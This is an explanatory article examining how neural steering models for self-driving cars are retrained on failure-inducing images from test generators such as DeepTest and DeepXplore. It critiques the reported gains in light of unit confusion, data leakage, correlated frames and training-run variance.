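# Retraining neural steering models on failure-inducing test inputs

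## What does it mean to retrain a steering network on inputs that made it fail?

A neural steering model is a network that takes images from a car's camera and outputs a steering angle. It learns from recordings of human driving, and it can make errors on images unlike those recordings, such as a darker or foggy picture of the same road. Since 2017, software testing researchers have built test generators, which produce such images automatically and check the model's output on each one. An image that exposes an error is called a failure-inducing input. Researchers can add these inputs to the training data and train the model again, hoping that it will steer better.

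The idea comes from ordinary software, where developers patch the bugs they find. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) made that comparison when it introduced one of the earliest test generators for steering models. A network has no faulty line of code to correct, so developers usually repair it by changing its training data.

### Learning to steer from recorded driving

*The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) describes its training data as pairs, each with a view of the road and the command a human driver gave at that moment. This basic method dates from 1989 and a system named ALVINN, whose network had only 30 hidden neurons. The chip maker NVIDIA returned to the method with DAVE-2, a design that later steering models often copy.

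*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes how the steering network DAVE-2 was trained. The team mounted three cameras behind a windshield and recorded video together with the driver's steering, read from the car's internal data network. By March 2016 they had about 72 hours of driving. They kept only the frames in which the driver was staying in a lane, sampled the video at ten frames per second, and raised the share of curves so that the model would not become biased towards driving straight. During training, the network computes a steering command for an image, and the training program compares it with the driver's command and adjusts the network's roughly 250,000 weights to reduce the difference.

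Good drivers seldom drift out of their lane, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of recovery. Bojarski and colleagues therefore shifted and rotated some images and changed the recorded command to one that would bring the car back into position within two seconds. They were training a steering model on transformed images a year before the first test generators for such networks appeared. The generators added a check on whether the model fails.

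Much of the testing research uses public data from Udacity, an online education company that ran a steering-prediction contest. The training data covers five drives totaling 1,694 seconds (about 28 minutes), according to *Controlling Steering Angle for Cooperative Self-driving Vehicles* (2019). Du, Guo and Simpson (2019), in *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition*, count 101,397 training frames and 5,615 test frames. Other papers give about 33,800 training images, a third as many, presumably because they use only one of the three cameras. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, examined the test images and found only sunny conditions.

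Tian and colleagues tested three models from the contest. Epoch is a single convolutional network, the standard type for images. Rambo merges three such networks and works on the differences between consecutive frames, while Chauffeur has a memory component that uses the previous 100 frames. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), the generator that came just before DeepTest, used three variants of DAVE-2 trained on the same data. These models are small by present standards, and steering angle is no longer the only target. Waymo's end-to-end driving challenge, for example, scores predicted trajectories instead.

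### Mean squared error, and in what units

The usual measure of a steering model's accuracy is the mean squared error, or MSE. For n images with recorded angles yᵢ and predicted angles ŷᵢ,

MSE = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

If a model's steering angles are off by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 on three images, the squared errors are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.16, and their mean, the MSE, is 0.06. Without the third image the MSE would be 0.01, so a few large errors can dominate it. The square root of the MSE (RMSE) is in the same units as the angle, and here it is about 0.24.

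It is hard to establish what those units are. NVIDIA's model outputs 1/r, the inverse of the turning radius in metres, which does not depend on the car, but converting it to an angle requires the car's geometry. If slip is ignored, the formula in *Real-to-Virtual Domain Unification for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2018) gives the steering wheel angle as 1/r times the wheelbase times the steering ratio. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *dwEgomotion_addOdometry steering angle value*, Pedro asked about a ratio of 14.8 in the company's sample code and was told that it converts the steering wheel angle into the angle of the road wheels. With that ratio and a wheelbase of 2.8 metres, a bend with a radius of 100 metres needs about 24° at the steering wheel and 1.6° at the road wheels.

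The papers disagree about what the steering labels in the Udacity data measure. Du and colleagues describe them as NVIDIA's 1/r. Tian and colleagues treat them as road-wheel angles, with a maximum of 25° to either side, scaled to run from −1 to 1. *Controlling Steering Angle for Cooperative Self-driving Vehicles* plots them as steering-wheel angles in radians, and *Deep Steering* (2017) rescales them to zero mean and unit variance. Ul Haq and colleagues found no stated unit and followed Tian and colleagues. Radians seem most likely, because the plot leaves out values beyond ±1, and labels scaled by the maximum angle would have no such values. An RMSE of 0.06 is 1.5° at the road wheels if the labels are scaled as Tian and colleagues assume. If they are steering-wheel angles in radians, it is 3.4° at the steering wheel, or roughly a quarter of a degree at the road wheels.

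Another problem is that the column of reported MSEs in *DeepTest* probably holds RMSEs. It lists 0.06 for both Rambo and Chauffeur, but the contest scored entries by RMSE. Oinar and Kim (2022), in *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction*, give Rambo's score as 0.056, and Ul Haq and colleagues give Chauffeur's as 0.058, both of which round to 0.06. The value of 0.10 that Tian and colleagues measured for Epoch also suggests mislabeling. If it were a true MSE, the RMSE would be 0.32, yet Du and colleagues, on a different part of the Udacity data, found that a network with an RMSE of 0.19 was hardly better than one that always predicts zero. It is therefore safest to compare errors within one study, before and after retraining.

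### A right answer for an image nobody drove through

A recorded image comes with the steering angle the driver used, but a transformed image, such as one with fog added, does not because nobody drove that road in those conditions. Hiring people to label thousands of images would defeat the purpose of automatic testing, and they may not be able to tell the right angle from a still picture.

When the correct steering angle for a generated image is unknown, test generators use a metamorphic relation, which is a rule for how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. Fog does not move the road, so the steering angle for a foggy copy should be about the same as for the original. The same rule applies to rain, blur and changes in brightness. It holds only roughly for small shifts and rotations, and does not hold for large ones.

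The strictest form of the relation would demand identical outputs for the two images. Tian and colleagues rejected it because several slightly different angles can all be safe, and a strict rule would report harmless variation as error. Their rule allows a margin:

(θ̂ᵢ − θₜᵢ)² ≤ λ · MSE_orig

Here θ̂ᵢ is the angle the driver chose for the original image, θₜᵢ is the model's prediction for the transformed image, and MSE_orig is the model's mean squared error on the original images. The constant λ sets the tolerance. A transformed image counts as a failure if it violates the inequality.

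The rule compares the prediction with the driver's angle, not with the model's prediction for the clear image. A model that was already far off in clear weather can therefore "fail" on the foggy copy even if the fog didn't change its prediction. The rule also allows larger errors from a less accurate model. With λ = 5 and an MSE of 0.10 for Epoch, the permitted error is 0.71, almost 18° on Tian's scale. If that 0.10 is really an RMSE, the MSE is 0.01 and the permitted error drops to less than 6°.

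The number of failures also depends on λ. Across the three models, Tian and colleagues report 9,018 failures in fog at λ = 1, 4,448 at λ = 5 and 2,801 at λ = 10. Rambo alone accounts for 4,112 of the failures at λ = 5. For simple transformations such as rotation, they counted failures only where the model's average error on the transformed images also stayed close to its error on the originals.

### Neuron coverage

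A generator can produce far more images than anyone wants to keep, so many generators use neuron coverage to choose among them. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that a set of inputs activates above a chosen threshold. Pei and colleagues introduced it by analogy with code coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests execute. *RobOT* (2021) points out that one input is enough to cover a neuron.

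In a toy network of eight neurons, a clear image of a left-hand bend activates neurons 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7, so coverage is 5/8, or 0.625. A foggy copy activates neurons 1, 2, 3 and 6. Because neuron 6 is new, coverage rises to 6/8, or 0.75, and the generator keeps the image. A brightened copy activates neurons 1, 2 and 5, which adds no coverage, so the generator discards it.

DeepTest does this on a larger scale. It takes a seed image, applies two transformations with randomly drawn strengths, and runs the result through the model. If coverage rises, it keeps the new image, uses it as a further seed, and gives the successful transformations priority. It moves on to another seed after a set number of failed attempts. A neuron counts as activated if its output, scaled relative to its layer, exceeds 0.2. From 100 seed images, the search produced 221 images for the Epoch model that together activated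 51% of its neurons, while 7,000 images made without guidance activated 41%.

Coverage doesn't measure whether the prediction is right. An image can activate a new neuron even when the network predicts a good steering angle, and an image that the network handles badly can add no coverage. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) notes in its survey of testing methods that there is disagreement over whether high coverage is a sensible goal.

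### The retraining loop

Retraining uses these pieces in sequence, which is easiest to follow in the foggy bend example. The numbers are invented and use the scale from −1 to 1, where negative means left.

The driver steered −0.20 on the original image, and the model predicts −0.16, which is close. The generator adds fog to a copy of the image and keeps the copy because it raises coverage. On the foggy copy, the model predicts +0.10, a slight right turn. The program squares the difference from the driver's angle, (−0.20 − 0.10)² = 0.09, and compares it with the tolerance, which is λ times the MSE on the original images. With λ = 5 and an MSE of 0.01, the tolerance is 0.05, so the foggy image is a failure-inducing input.

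Next the foggy image needs a label, since the network can learn only from pairs of image and angle. The simplest choice is to copy the driver's −0.20 from the clear image. This relies a second time on the metamorphic relation, the assumption that fog should not change the steering. If the relation is wrong for some transformation, the training data will contain a wrong answer. Pei and colleagues instead let several networks vote on the label, though they retrained classifiers of handwritten digits, not steering models.

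Developers then add the labelled image to the old training data. They keep the old data because a network trained only on foggy bends could lose accuracy on clear roads. The proportion of new images varies widely; Pei and colleagues added 100 generated images to 60,000 originals. Retraining can start from scratch or continue from the current weights. Continuing takes less compute, but it also gives the model more training than the original had.

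Suppose the retrained model now predicts −0.14 for the foggy bend. The squared error is 0.0036, well inside the tolerance, but this shows only that the model has fitted an image it trained on. Evaluation needs other images, preferably from other stretches of road, because at 20 frames per second neighbouring frames are almost identical.

Not every study selects the failures before retraining. In DeepTest's retraining experiment, Tian and colleagues added fog and rain to recorded images and trained Epoch on a random 66% of the results, whether or not the model had failed on them. The lower error they reported is therefore evidence about training on transformed images, but it is only weak evidence about whether selecting failures helps.

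### Three claims that need different evidence

"Retraining improves the model" can mean that error falls on clean data, that is, on recorded images without any test transformation. This is the closest to the ordinary meaning of accuracy, and testing it requires clean images from drives not used in training. Training on transformed images can instead increase this error. Du and colleagues trained DAVE-2's design with only flips and cropping and reached an RMSE of 0.09 on clean validation images, but training with large rotations, heavy shadows and strong brightness changes gave 0.19. They suspected that 32 passes through the data were too few for such drastic changes.

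Improvement can also mean lower error on new images made with the same transformations as the retraining images. For example, a model retrained on foggy copies of some images may be tested on foggy copies of others, made with the same filter. Its error should fall, because the training and test images share the filter's peculiarities. This is still useful if the filter resembles the fog a car will meet.

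The most ambitious claim is that retraining reduces error under conditions the network was not retrained on. A study can test this by evaluating on a transformation left out of retraining, such as rain after retraining on fog, or on real fog filmed from a moving car. The second test isn't possible with Udacity's test recording, which was filmed in sunny weather. Tian and colleagues made their fog by combining Adobe Photoshop filters, and used it both to retrain Epoch and to evaluate it, so a lower error on those images could come from adapting to the filter as easily as from learning to find the road in poor visibility.

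## What gains did the first studies report, and could extra training or chance explain them?

Pei and colleagues reported that retraining on images from DeepXplore improved accuracy by up to 3%, and Tian and colleagues reported a gain of up to 46% from retraining with DeepTest. The two percentages measure different quantities, and only the second comes from a steering model.

### DeepXplore's search for disagreement

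DeepXplore needs two or more networks that do the same job. If one steers left on an image and the others steer right, at least one is probably wrong, and nobody has to label the image to discover this. The program starts with an image on which the networks agree and changes the pixels until one network gives a different answer.

To guide the changes, Pei and colleagues combined their two aims, disagreement and neuron coverage, into one quantity. The program picks one network, j, at random and looks for an image x that gives a high value of

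Σ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · fₙ(x)

Here c is the class on which the networks agreed at the start, and Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to it. The first term sums over every network except j, so it rewards images on which those networks keep their original answer. The second rewards images that push network j away from that answer. In the third, fₙ(x) is the output of a neuron that no earlier test image has activated. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the second and third terms.

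The program maximizes this total by gradient ascent. It calculates how the total would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, adjusts the pixels slightly to raise the total, and repeats. Training uses the same kind of calculation but changes the weights instead of the image.

Suppose three networks each give a probability of 0.9 that an image shows the digit 7, the chosen neuron outputs 0.1, λ₁ is 1 and λ₂ is 0.5. The total is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95. After several steps, the first two networks give 0.85 and 0.80, the third gives 0.30, and the neuron outputs 0.6. The total is now 0.85 + 0.80 − 0.30 + 0.30 = 1.65. If the third network gives another digit a probability above 0.30, its prediction differs from the other two and DeepXplore keeps the image.

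Pei and colleagues allowed only certain changes to images, because an unrestricted search could produce pictures that no camera would take. One setting brightens or darkens the whole picture evenly, another alters a single small rectangle, and a third adds tiny black patches that imitate dirt on the lens. In their best-known example, a DAVE-2 model correctly output a left turn for an image of a bend, but output a right turn, towards the guardrail, for a slightly darker copy.

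The method cannot find a mistake that all the networks share. Pei and colleagues thought this was unlikely to matter much, because developers usually build and train their networks independently. But the three steering models in the study were variants of one design trained on the same recordings.

### A gain on handwritten digits

Pei and colleagues searched for failures in 15 networks, including the three steering models, but they retrained only LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5, small networks that classify handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. The gain of up to 3% comes only from these digit classifiers.

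Pei and colleagues measured the steering models' accuracy as 1 − MSE, which ranged from 99.91% to 99.96%, so a gain would have been hard to show. The lower figure corresponds to an MSE of 0.0009 and an RMSE of 0.03, while Rambo, the runner-up in the Udacity contest, had an RMSE of 0.056. Such a large advantage for plain DAVE-2 variants is surprising, so the study may have used a different scale for the angles or easier test images.

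The DeepXplore team added 100 of its generated images to the training data and retrained for five epochs, or passes through that data. For comparison, the team retrained with 100 randomly chosen inputs and with 100 adversarial images, which carry tiny changes designed to fool a network. The average improvement was 1–3% larger with DeepXplore's images than with the alternatives.

Each version of the network received the same number of new images, so extra data or training cannot explain why one did better than another. The size of the difference is harder to explain. The three networks started with accuracies of 98.33%, 98.59% and 98.96%, so none could have gained more than 1.67 percentage points on the same test images. A difference of 3 points is possible only if accuracy fell in the comparison groups, or if the team measured from a lower starting point or on harder images.

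Chance could affect the reported difference through the choice of test images or through training. The effect of the test images is small because MNIST has 10,000 of them. At an accuracy of 98.5%, that gives a standard error of about 0.12 percentage points, far less than the reported difference.

Training results can vary much more. In the 2020 paper *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, Pham, Qian and colleagues repeatedly trained six networks, including the same three LeNets, with identical data and settings. Over 16 runs, LeNet-1's accuracy ranged from 87.8% to 98.6%. LeNet-5's ranged from 8.6% to 99.0% because four of its runs failed almost completely.

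Such differences arise because training starts from random weights and takes the images in a random order. A developer can make both repeatable by setting the random seed, the number from which a program derives its random choices. Some variation remains because a graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order between runs, which changes the rounding errors. Pham and colleagues found that the accuracy of a larger image classifier varied between 77.3% and 80.2% even with all seeds fixed.

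These ranges probably overstate the problem for DeepXplore. One bad run among 16 can greatly widen a range, and training that continues from existing weights should vary less than training from scratch. Still, Pei and colleagues averaged their timing measurements over ten runs but described no repeated runs for the retraining experiment. Without repeats, it is impossible to tell whether a 1% difference was larger than the usual variation between runs.

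### DeepTest's 46%

Tian and colleagues tested three steering models, which had placed second, third and sixth in the Udacity contest, and retrained only the sixth-place one, Epoch. No trained weights for Epoch were public, so they had trained it themselves on the contest's training set, CH2_002.

DeepTest can apply nine transformations. It changes brightness by adding a constant to every pixel and contrast by multiplying every pixel by a factor. It can also shift, enlarge, shear, rotate or blur an image, and add fog or rain. The retraining experiment used only fog and rain, and did not use the coverage-guided search. On a set of images that broke the team's tolerance rule, the model's MSE was 0.41, compared with 0.035 on the matching originals. The team did not test whether retraining on that set would help.

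The foggy and rainy images came from HMB_3, a recording that is not part of CH2_002. The team added a random 66% of them to the original training data and retrained Epoch, then tested the old and new models on the remaining 34% and on the clear originals of those images. In the results below, the last two columns are calculated from the reported errors.

| Test images | Error before | Error after | Reduction | Reduction that rounding allows |
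|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.10 | 0.09 | 10% | 0–19% |
| Fog | 0.18 | 0.10 | 44% | 40–49% |
| Rain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 46% | 40–52% |

In the last row, error on images with artificial rain fell by 46%, since (0.13 − 0.07) / 0.13 = 0.46. Tian and colleagues describe this reduction in error as an improvement in accuracy of up to 46%. On clear images, error fell by 10%, but because the team rounded the errors to two decimals, the true reduction could be anywhere from 0% to 19%.

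If these errors are also mislabeled RMSEs, the squared errors fell by 19% on clear images, 69% in fog and 71% in rain. Squaring makes the percentages larger, but most of the gain is still in fog and rain.

The table shows that after retraining, the model oddly did better in rain than on clear images, with an error of 0.07 compared with 0.09. Before retraining it had done worse in rain, as one would expect. Artificial rain hides parts of the road and adds no information about where it goes, so if the model had simply learned to ignore rain, its error on rainy images should have fallen only to about the level for clear ones. The rest of the drop more likely came from the model learning the rainy version of this particular drive.

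### What else changed between the two Epoch models

A fair test of retraining would change only the images of interest, but DeepTest's experiment changed several things at once.

Retraining also increased the amount of training data. HMB_3 appears to be the Udacity test recording, which has 5,614 images by the count in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021). If the team transformed every frame in both ways, 66% of the resulting images is about 7,400, which would make the training set 22% larger. With the same number of epochs, the network's weights would also receive 22% more updates. If the team continued training the existing model, the new model had a second round of training on top of the first. Tian and colleagues do not say whether they continued from that model or started from scratch, and they describe no comparison model trained for equally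 long on the old data.

Longer training matters most if the original model had not finished learning, and there is some reason to suspect this. Epoch's error in the contest was 0.08, while the team's own version had an error of 0.10. After retraining, its error on clear images was 0.09, still higher than the contest figure, although the test images may have differed. Better ordinary training might therefore have helped clear-weather accuracy as much as the new images did.

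Another group's paper, *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (2019), reports an MSE of 0.03 for an Epoch model trained on 33,608 Udacity images. This does not show how good DeepTest's starting model was, because DeepTest's 0.10 could be an MSE or an RMSE. DeepTest's model was much worse if 0.10 is an MSE on the same scale, but if it is an RMSE, the corresponding MSE is 0.01 and DeepTest's model was better.

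The retrained model had also been trained on the test drive. The original Epoch was trained on CH2_002 and tested on HMB_3, which was not in its training data. Retraining added thousands of HMB_3 frames, each labelled with the human driver's steering angle. The fog and rain changed how the frames looked, but the bends, lane markings and steering angles matched those of the test images. Training on the same drive could by itself reduce the error, even on clear images.

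Three additional versions of Epoch would help to separate these explanations:

- a version that continues training on CH2_002 alone, for as many updates as the retrained model received, to measure the effect of extra training;
- a version that also receives clear frames from HMB_3, to measure the effect of knowing the test drive;
- a version that receives foggy and rainy copies of CH2_002 frames and none from HMB_3, to measure what the weather images contribute on a drive the model has not seen.

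The last of these versions is the most useful for judging DeepTest's claim, because a developer who adds fog to old recordings wants the car to cope with fog on other roads. If that version had reached an error of 0.10 on foggy HMB_3 images, the improvement could not have come from training on that drive.

### Near-copies on both sides of the split

The random split between retraining and test images makes the problem worse. *Controlling Steering Angle for Cooperative Self-driving Vehicles* gives a rate of about 20 frames per second. At that rate, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves only about 70 centimetres between frames, and the driver's steering angle barely changes.

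The retraining set held a random 66% of the images, so the chance that it included neither immediate neighbour of a given rainy test image is 0.34 × 0.34, or about 12%. About 88% of the rainy test images therefore have a rainy neighbour in the retraining set, taken a twentieth of a second earlier or later. Almost 99% have one within a tenth of a second. A network could do well on this test by memorising the retraining images and repeating the steering angle from nearly the same spot.

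Some test images may match the retraining images even more closely. The team describe a random sample of the synthetic images and do not say that they kept the two versions of each frame together. If they drew the images individually, the foggy copy of a frame would be in the retraining set for about two thirds of the rainy test images.

This is a form of data leakage, in which information about the test data reaches the model during training. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) gives an almost identical example, in which one of two consecutive video frames is in the training set and the other is in the test set. The images are not identical, so a search for exact duplicates would miss them.

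Steering researchers knew about the problem at the time. *End-to-End Deep Learning for Steering Autonomous Vehicles Considering Temporal Dependencies* (2017) criticizes an earlier study for taking its test data in random chunks from every video file, which made steering much easier to predict. The 2017 paper instead uses two complete video files, with an hour of driving, for testing and the other nine for training and validation.

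A compromise is to divide each recording into longer blocks. *Event-based Vision meets Deep Learning on Steering Prediction for Self-driving Cars* (2018) says that a random division of frames would give over-optimistic results, and instead alternates 40-second training blocks with 20-second test blocks. At 20 frames per second, a test block has 400 frames, and only the first and last are next to a training frame. The model is still tested on the same road in the same light, so the results show how well it predicts steering in the missing parts of a drive it was trained on.

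Random splits remained in use after these warnings. *Vision-Guided Forecasting* (2021) splits CH2_002 randomly, with two thirds for training, on the grounds that the data has no predefined split. In interviews for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026), one practitioner described pooling images from several vehicles and drawing 70% at random for training. Many participants agreed that leakage makes performance look better than it is. One noticed a problem because a model did unexpectedly well in situations for which the team had little data.

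Holding out complete drives may not prevent leakage if the car returns to the same road. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reviews evidence from nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two large driving datasets whose training and test recordings cover some of the same places. When researchers separated the data by location, the performance of models that draw road maps dropped significantly. Those models do a different task from Epoch, so we can't use the size of that drop to estimate how much of DeepTest's gain came from leakage.

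The leakage should have helped the retrained model on clear images too, because it had trained on altered copies of nearby frames, and possibly of the test frames themselves, with the correct steering angles. Yet its error on clear images fell by only 0.01.

### How much evidence is in 1,000 frames?

Correlated frames also make a result look more certain than it is, even when no test frame has a neighbour in the training set. If a steering model predicts the wrong angle on a bend, its predictions will usually stay wrong for several seconds, so at 20 frames per second one mistake can fill 60 or 80 frames.

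A simple formula shows how much this matters. Let ρ be the correlation between the error on one frame and the error on the next, and suppose that it decays steadily with distance: ρ² for frames two apart, ρ³ for frames three apart, and so on. Compared with independent frames, the variance of the average error is then larger by a factor of about

1 + 2(ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + …) = (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)

Dividing the number of frames n by this factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent frames that would determine the average equally well:

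n(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

If the errors on consecutive frames have a correlation of ρ = 0.95 (squared errors, for an MSE), 1,000 frames count as 1,000 × 0.05 / 1.95, or about 26, independent frames. The 1,000 frames cover only 50 seconds of driving.

Suppose a retrained model's squared error is on average 0.01 lower than the original model's, and the frame-by-frame differences between them have a standard deviation of 0.08. With 1,000 independent frames, the standard error is 0.08 / √1000, or 0.0025, so the improvement is four standard errors, which is strong evidence. With 26 effective frames, the standard error is 0.016, which is larger than the improvement.

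For a recording of 5,614 frames, the formula gives an effective size of about 144 if ρ is 0.95 and 28 if ρ is 0.99. Tian and colleagues did not report the correlation, so the effective size for their test is unknown. Choosing a third of the frames at random doesn't change the effective size much, because the chosen frames still cover the whole drive and remain close together.

The formula estimates how well the frames determine the model's average error on drives like this one, and it assumes that the recording is typical. But all 5,614 frames come from less than five minutes on one road, with one camera and one kind of light, so the experiment has a sample of only one drive for judging whether retraining helps on other roads.

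Tian and colleagues write that accuracy improved significantly in all three rows of the table, but they report no statistical test. Tests that treat frames as independent would not help much. Elsewhere in the study, such tests give p-values below 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ for differences in neuron coverage between left and right turns, although the team rates several of these differences as negligible in size. A p-value that small corresponds to a difference of about 8.2 standard errors. If neighbouring frames had a correlation of 0.95, the standard error would be about six times as large, and the same difference would be only 1.3 standard errors, which is not significant.

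### The luck of a single training run

The table compares one original Epoch with one retrained Epoch, so a longer test drive would reduce the uncertainty from the test frames but not the uncertainty from training. If the team had trained the original again with another seed and no new images, its error on clear images might have been 0.09 or 0.11.

No figures are available for how much Epoch varies in this way. The nearest evidence concerds a larger driving model that controls both speed and steering in a simulator. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes training this model 12 times on the same 10 hours of driving, changing only the seed. The share of trips the car completed varied by up to 42% in dense traffic and up to 23% on empty roads.

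One of these models tended to collide with other vehicles, while another stopped so often that it ran out of time. Such differences would not necessarily show up in the average steering error, which probably varies less than the number of completed trips. The study still shows that two driving models can differ considerably even when trained on exactly the same data.

Starting from weights already trained to recognize objects reduced the variation, from 23% to 4% on empty roads but only from 42% to 38% in dense traffic. This suggests that retraining from existing weights may depend less on chance than training from scratch. A team that continues training should still repeat the process with several seeds for both the retrained model and the comparison model.

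It also helps to test on a second set of images. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets and Distributions* (2023) finds that when image classifiers are trained repeatedly with different seeds, the runs that do unusually well on one test set do no better than average on another. A steering model that does well on HMB_3 by luck would therefore probably lose that advantage on a different drive.

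Chance is unlikely to explain the whole improvement in fog and rain. Errors fell by more than 40% in both, and a network that trains on a filter should get better at images made with that filter. But rounding, a different seed, longer training or familiarity with the drive could each explain the improvement of 0.01 on clear images.

Many studies of that period had the same weakness. Pham and colleagues randomly sampled 454 papers from leading conferences in software engineering, AI and computer systems. Of the 225 that trained and evaluated networks, only about 19.5% used repeated identical runs. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (2018) is an early exception among the retraining studies. It gives means and standard deviations for its retrained models, including a version of DAVE-2.

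### Later tests of the two tools

No one appears to have published a repeat of DeepTest's experiment on Epoch with the missing controls, or of DeepXplore's experiment on the three LeNets. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) also uses LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5 and examines retraining, but it replicates a later study by Yan and colleagues.

The closest experiment to a retest of DeepTest used image classifiers. *Provably Valid and Diverse Mutations of Real-World Media Data for DNN Testing* (2021) used several test generators to collect images on which a classifier failed, then retrained the classifier on each generator's images. Retraining on DeepTest's images lowered the classifier's accuracy. The paper attributes this to the way DeepTest may rotate, shift or shear the same image several times, until it is hard to recognize, while keeping its original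 label.

This experiment accounts for extra training better than the original did. For one of the two image collections, the researchers note that accuracy had stopped rising with further training on the original data, so more training alone should not have produced a gain. They were also promoting a competing generator, DeepWalk, which came out best. Their result conflicts less with DeepTest's than it may seem, because Epoch's retraining images had only fog or rain added, without the geometric changes that the researchers blame for the loss.

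Later studies of classifiers have also tried to keep retraining and test images separate. *DeepGD* (2023) reports accuracy on the original test set and on a new set, made by applying five transformations to the test images. Its authors consider the new set the fairer comparison because it contains none of the exact inputs used for retraining. But they seem to have drawn those inputs from the same test images, so the new set may include transformed copies of images the model has already learned. DeepTest had a similar overlap, since its retraining data included foggy and rainy versions of its clear test images.

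## What steering angle should the network learn for a failing input?

Developers must choose a steering angle for each generated image before training on it. DeepTest's retraining experiment kept the human driver's angle from the original frame. That is reasonable when the generated image adds fog, but it would teach the network the wrong angle for an image shifted sideways.

### Where the label can come from

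Most studies keep the original angle, which takes no extra work. This approach assumes that the driver steered well and that the metamorphic relation holds. It fails if the new picture shows the road from a different position, or if the generator has redrawn the road.

Pei and colleagues took a majority vote among their networks, assuming that the majority is more likely to be correct. Steering models output numbers, so a team would have to use the mean or the median instead. If three models predict −0.20, −0.18 and +0.10 for a left-hand bend, the mean is −0.09, about half the angle that two of them predicted, and the median is −0.18. The median is less affected by one stray prediction, but neither helps if most of the models make the same mistake.

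Voting is also less reliable on images that expose disagreement. Suppose three models each choose the correct direction, left or right, with probability q, independently of one another. Exactly two are right with probability 3q²(1 − q), and exactly one is right with probability 3q(1 − q)². When the models split two to one, the majority is therefore right with probability

3q²(1 − q) / [3q²(1 − q) + 3q(1 − q)²] = q

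With q = 0.9, a tenth of the labels on such images point the wrong way, although the majority is wrong on only 2.8% of all images. DeepXplore, however, searches for inputs that change only one network's answer, so the vote will usually return the original prediction.

A third option is to calculate a new angle from the geometry of the change, as NVIDIA did for DAVE-2. This requires a known change in the car's position, and assumptions about its speed and how quickly it should recover.

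In simulation, the car's position is known, so a controller can compute a steering angle to use as the label at any position. The label is only as good as the controller, and the simulated images may not resemble real ones. Simulation also makes it easy to collect data on new roads. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) collected perturbed images on randomly generated roads and fine-tuned DAVE-2 on them for one epoch. Another option is to record an expert's corrections while the model drives.

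People can label images too, but they do not always agree. In a survey for *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024), participants judged whether the road in pairs of images had the same shape and turned the same way. Fewer than two thirds of them agreed on 21 of the 108 pairs. Estimating a steering angle to within a degree would be much harder.

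### Which transformations change the right angle

The table sorts common transformations by their effect on the correct angle.

| Transformation | What the new image resembles | Correct angle |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, contrast, blur, fog | The same position with a poorer or different view | Unchanged |
| Rain, snow | The same position, perhaps with less grip | Roughly unchanged |
| New background, same road | The same position in other surroundings | Unchanged |
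| Mirror image | A bend in the opposite direction | Same size, opposite sign |
| Sideways translation | A car pointing in a different direction | Changed |
| Horizontal shear | A car in a different part of the lane | Changed |
| Rotation of the picture | A tilted camera or a sloping road | Unclear if large |
| Enlargement | A camera with a longer lens | Unclear if large |

Studies disagree about how to handle rain and snow. Tian and colleagues assumed that rain leaves the correct angle unchanged. The diffusion study excluded both rain and snow because a slippery road can require different steering, although it kept "winter" as a setting. The correct angle probably changes little on ordinary bends, where a careful driver mainly slows down and the radius of the bend still largely determines the angle.

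Translation matters because it moves the point where the lane lines meet in the distance. In an image 640 pixels wide with a 60° field of view, shifting it 50 pixels sideways has roughly the same effect as turning the car by 5°. DeepTest used translations of 10 to 100 pixels.

Shear, which slides each row of the picture sideways by a different amount, imitates a change of lane position. Let h be the camera's height above a flat road, and consider a line that runs along the road at a sideways distance X from the camera. In the image, at a distance y below the horizon, this line appears at the horizontal position

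x = (X / h) · y

A horizontal shear with factor s, measured from the horizon, adds s·y to x:

x = ((X + s·h) / h) · y

This is how the line would look at a sideways distance of X + s·h. With the camera 1.4 metres above the road, a shear factor of 0.1 has the same effect as moving the car 14 centimetres, and a factor of 1 the same effect as moving it 1.4 metres. DeepTest used factors from 0.1 to 1, in one direction. If the program measures the shear from the top of the image, the horizon also moves, which adds an apparent change of heading.

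Tian and colleagues recognised part of this problem, noting that the correct angle is hard to define after a 30° rotation. They also inspected the 6,339 failures they had counted at their chosen settings and judged 130 to be false alarms, in which the model's angle was actually safe. False alarms made up about 8% of the failures for simple transformations, 3% for rain and under 1% for fog. They illustrate false alarms with two images, one translated and one sheared.

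### A car half a metre off centre

Suppose a generator shifts an image so that the car appears 0.5 metres to one side of the lane centre on a straight road. The human driver was steering straight, so the inherited label is zero. A car that followed this label would stay 0.5 metres off centre.

To find a better label, suppose the car travels at 15 metres per second and should reach the centre in two seconds. It covers s = 30 metres in that time. On a gentle curve of radius r, a car moves sideways by about s²/(2r), so

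r = s² / (2 × 0.5) = 900 metres

With a wheelbase of 2.7 metres, the angle at the road wheels is about 2.7/900 = 0.003 radians, or 0.17°. In DAVE-2's units, the label would be 1/900, or about 0.0011 per metre, instead of zero.

This curve brings the car to the centre but leaves it pointing 1.9° across the lane. Bojarski and colleagues chose labels that would restore both position and direction within two seconds. They do not give a formula, but one simple way is to steer towards the centre for one second and away from it for the next. This requires twice the steering angle, about 0.34° at the start.

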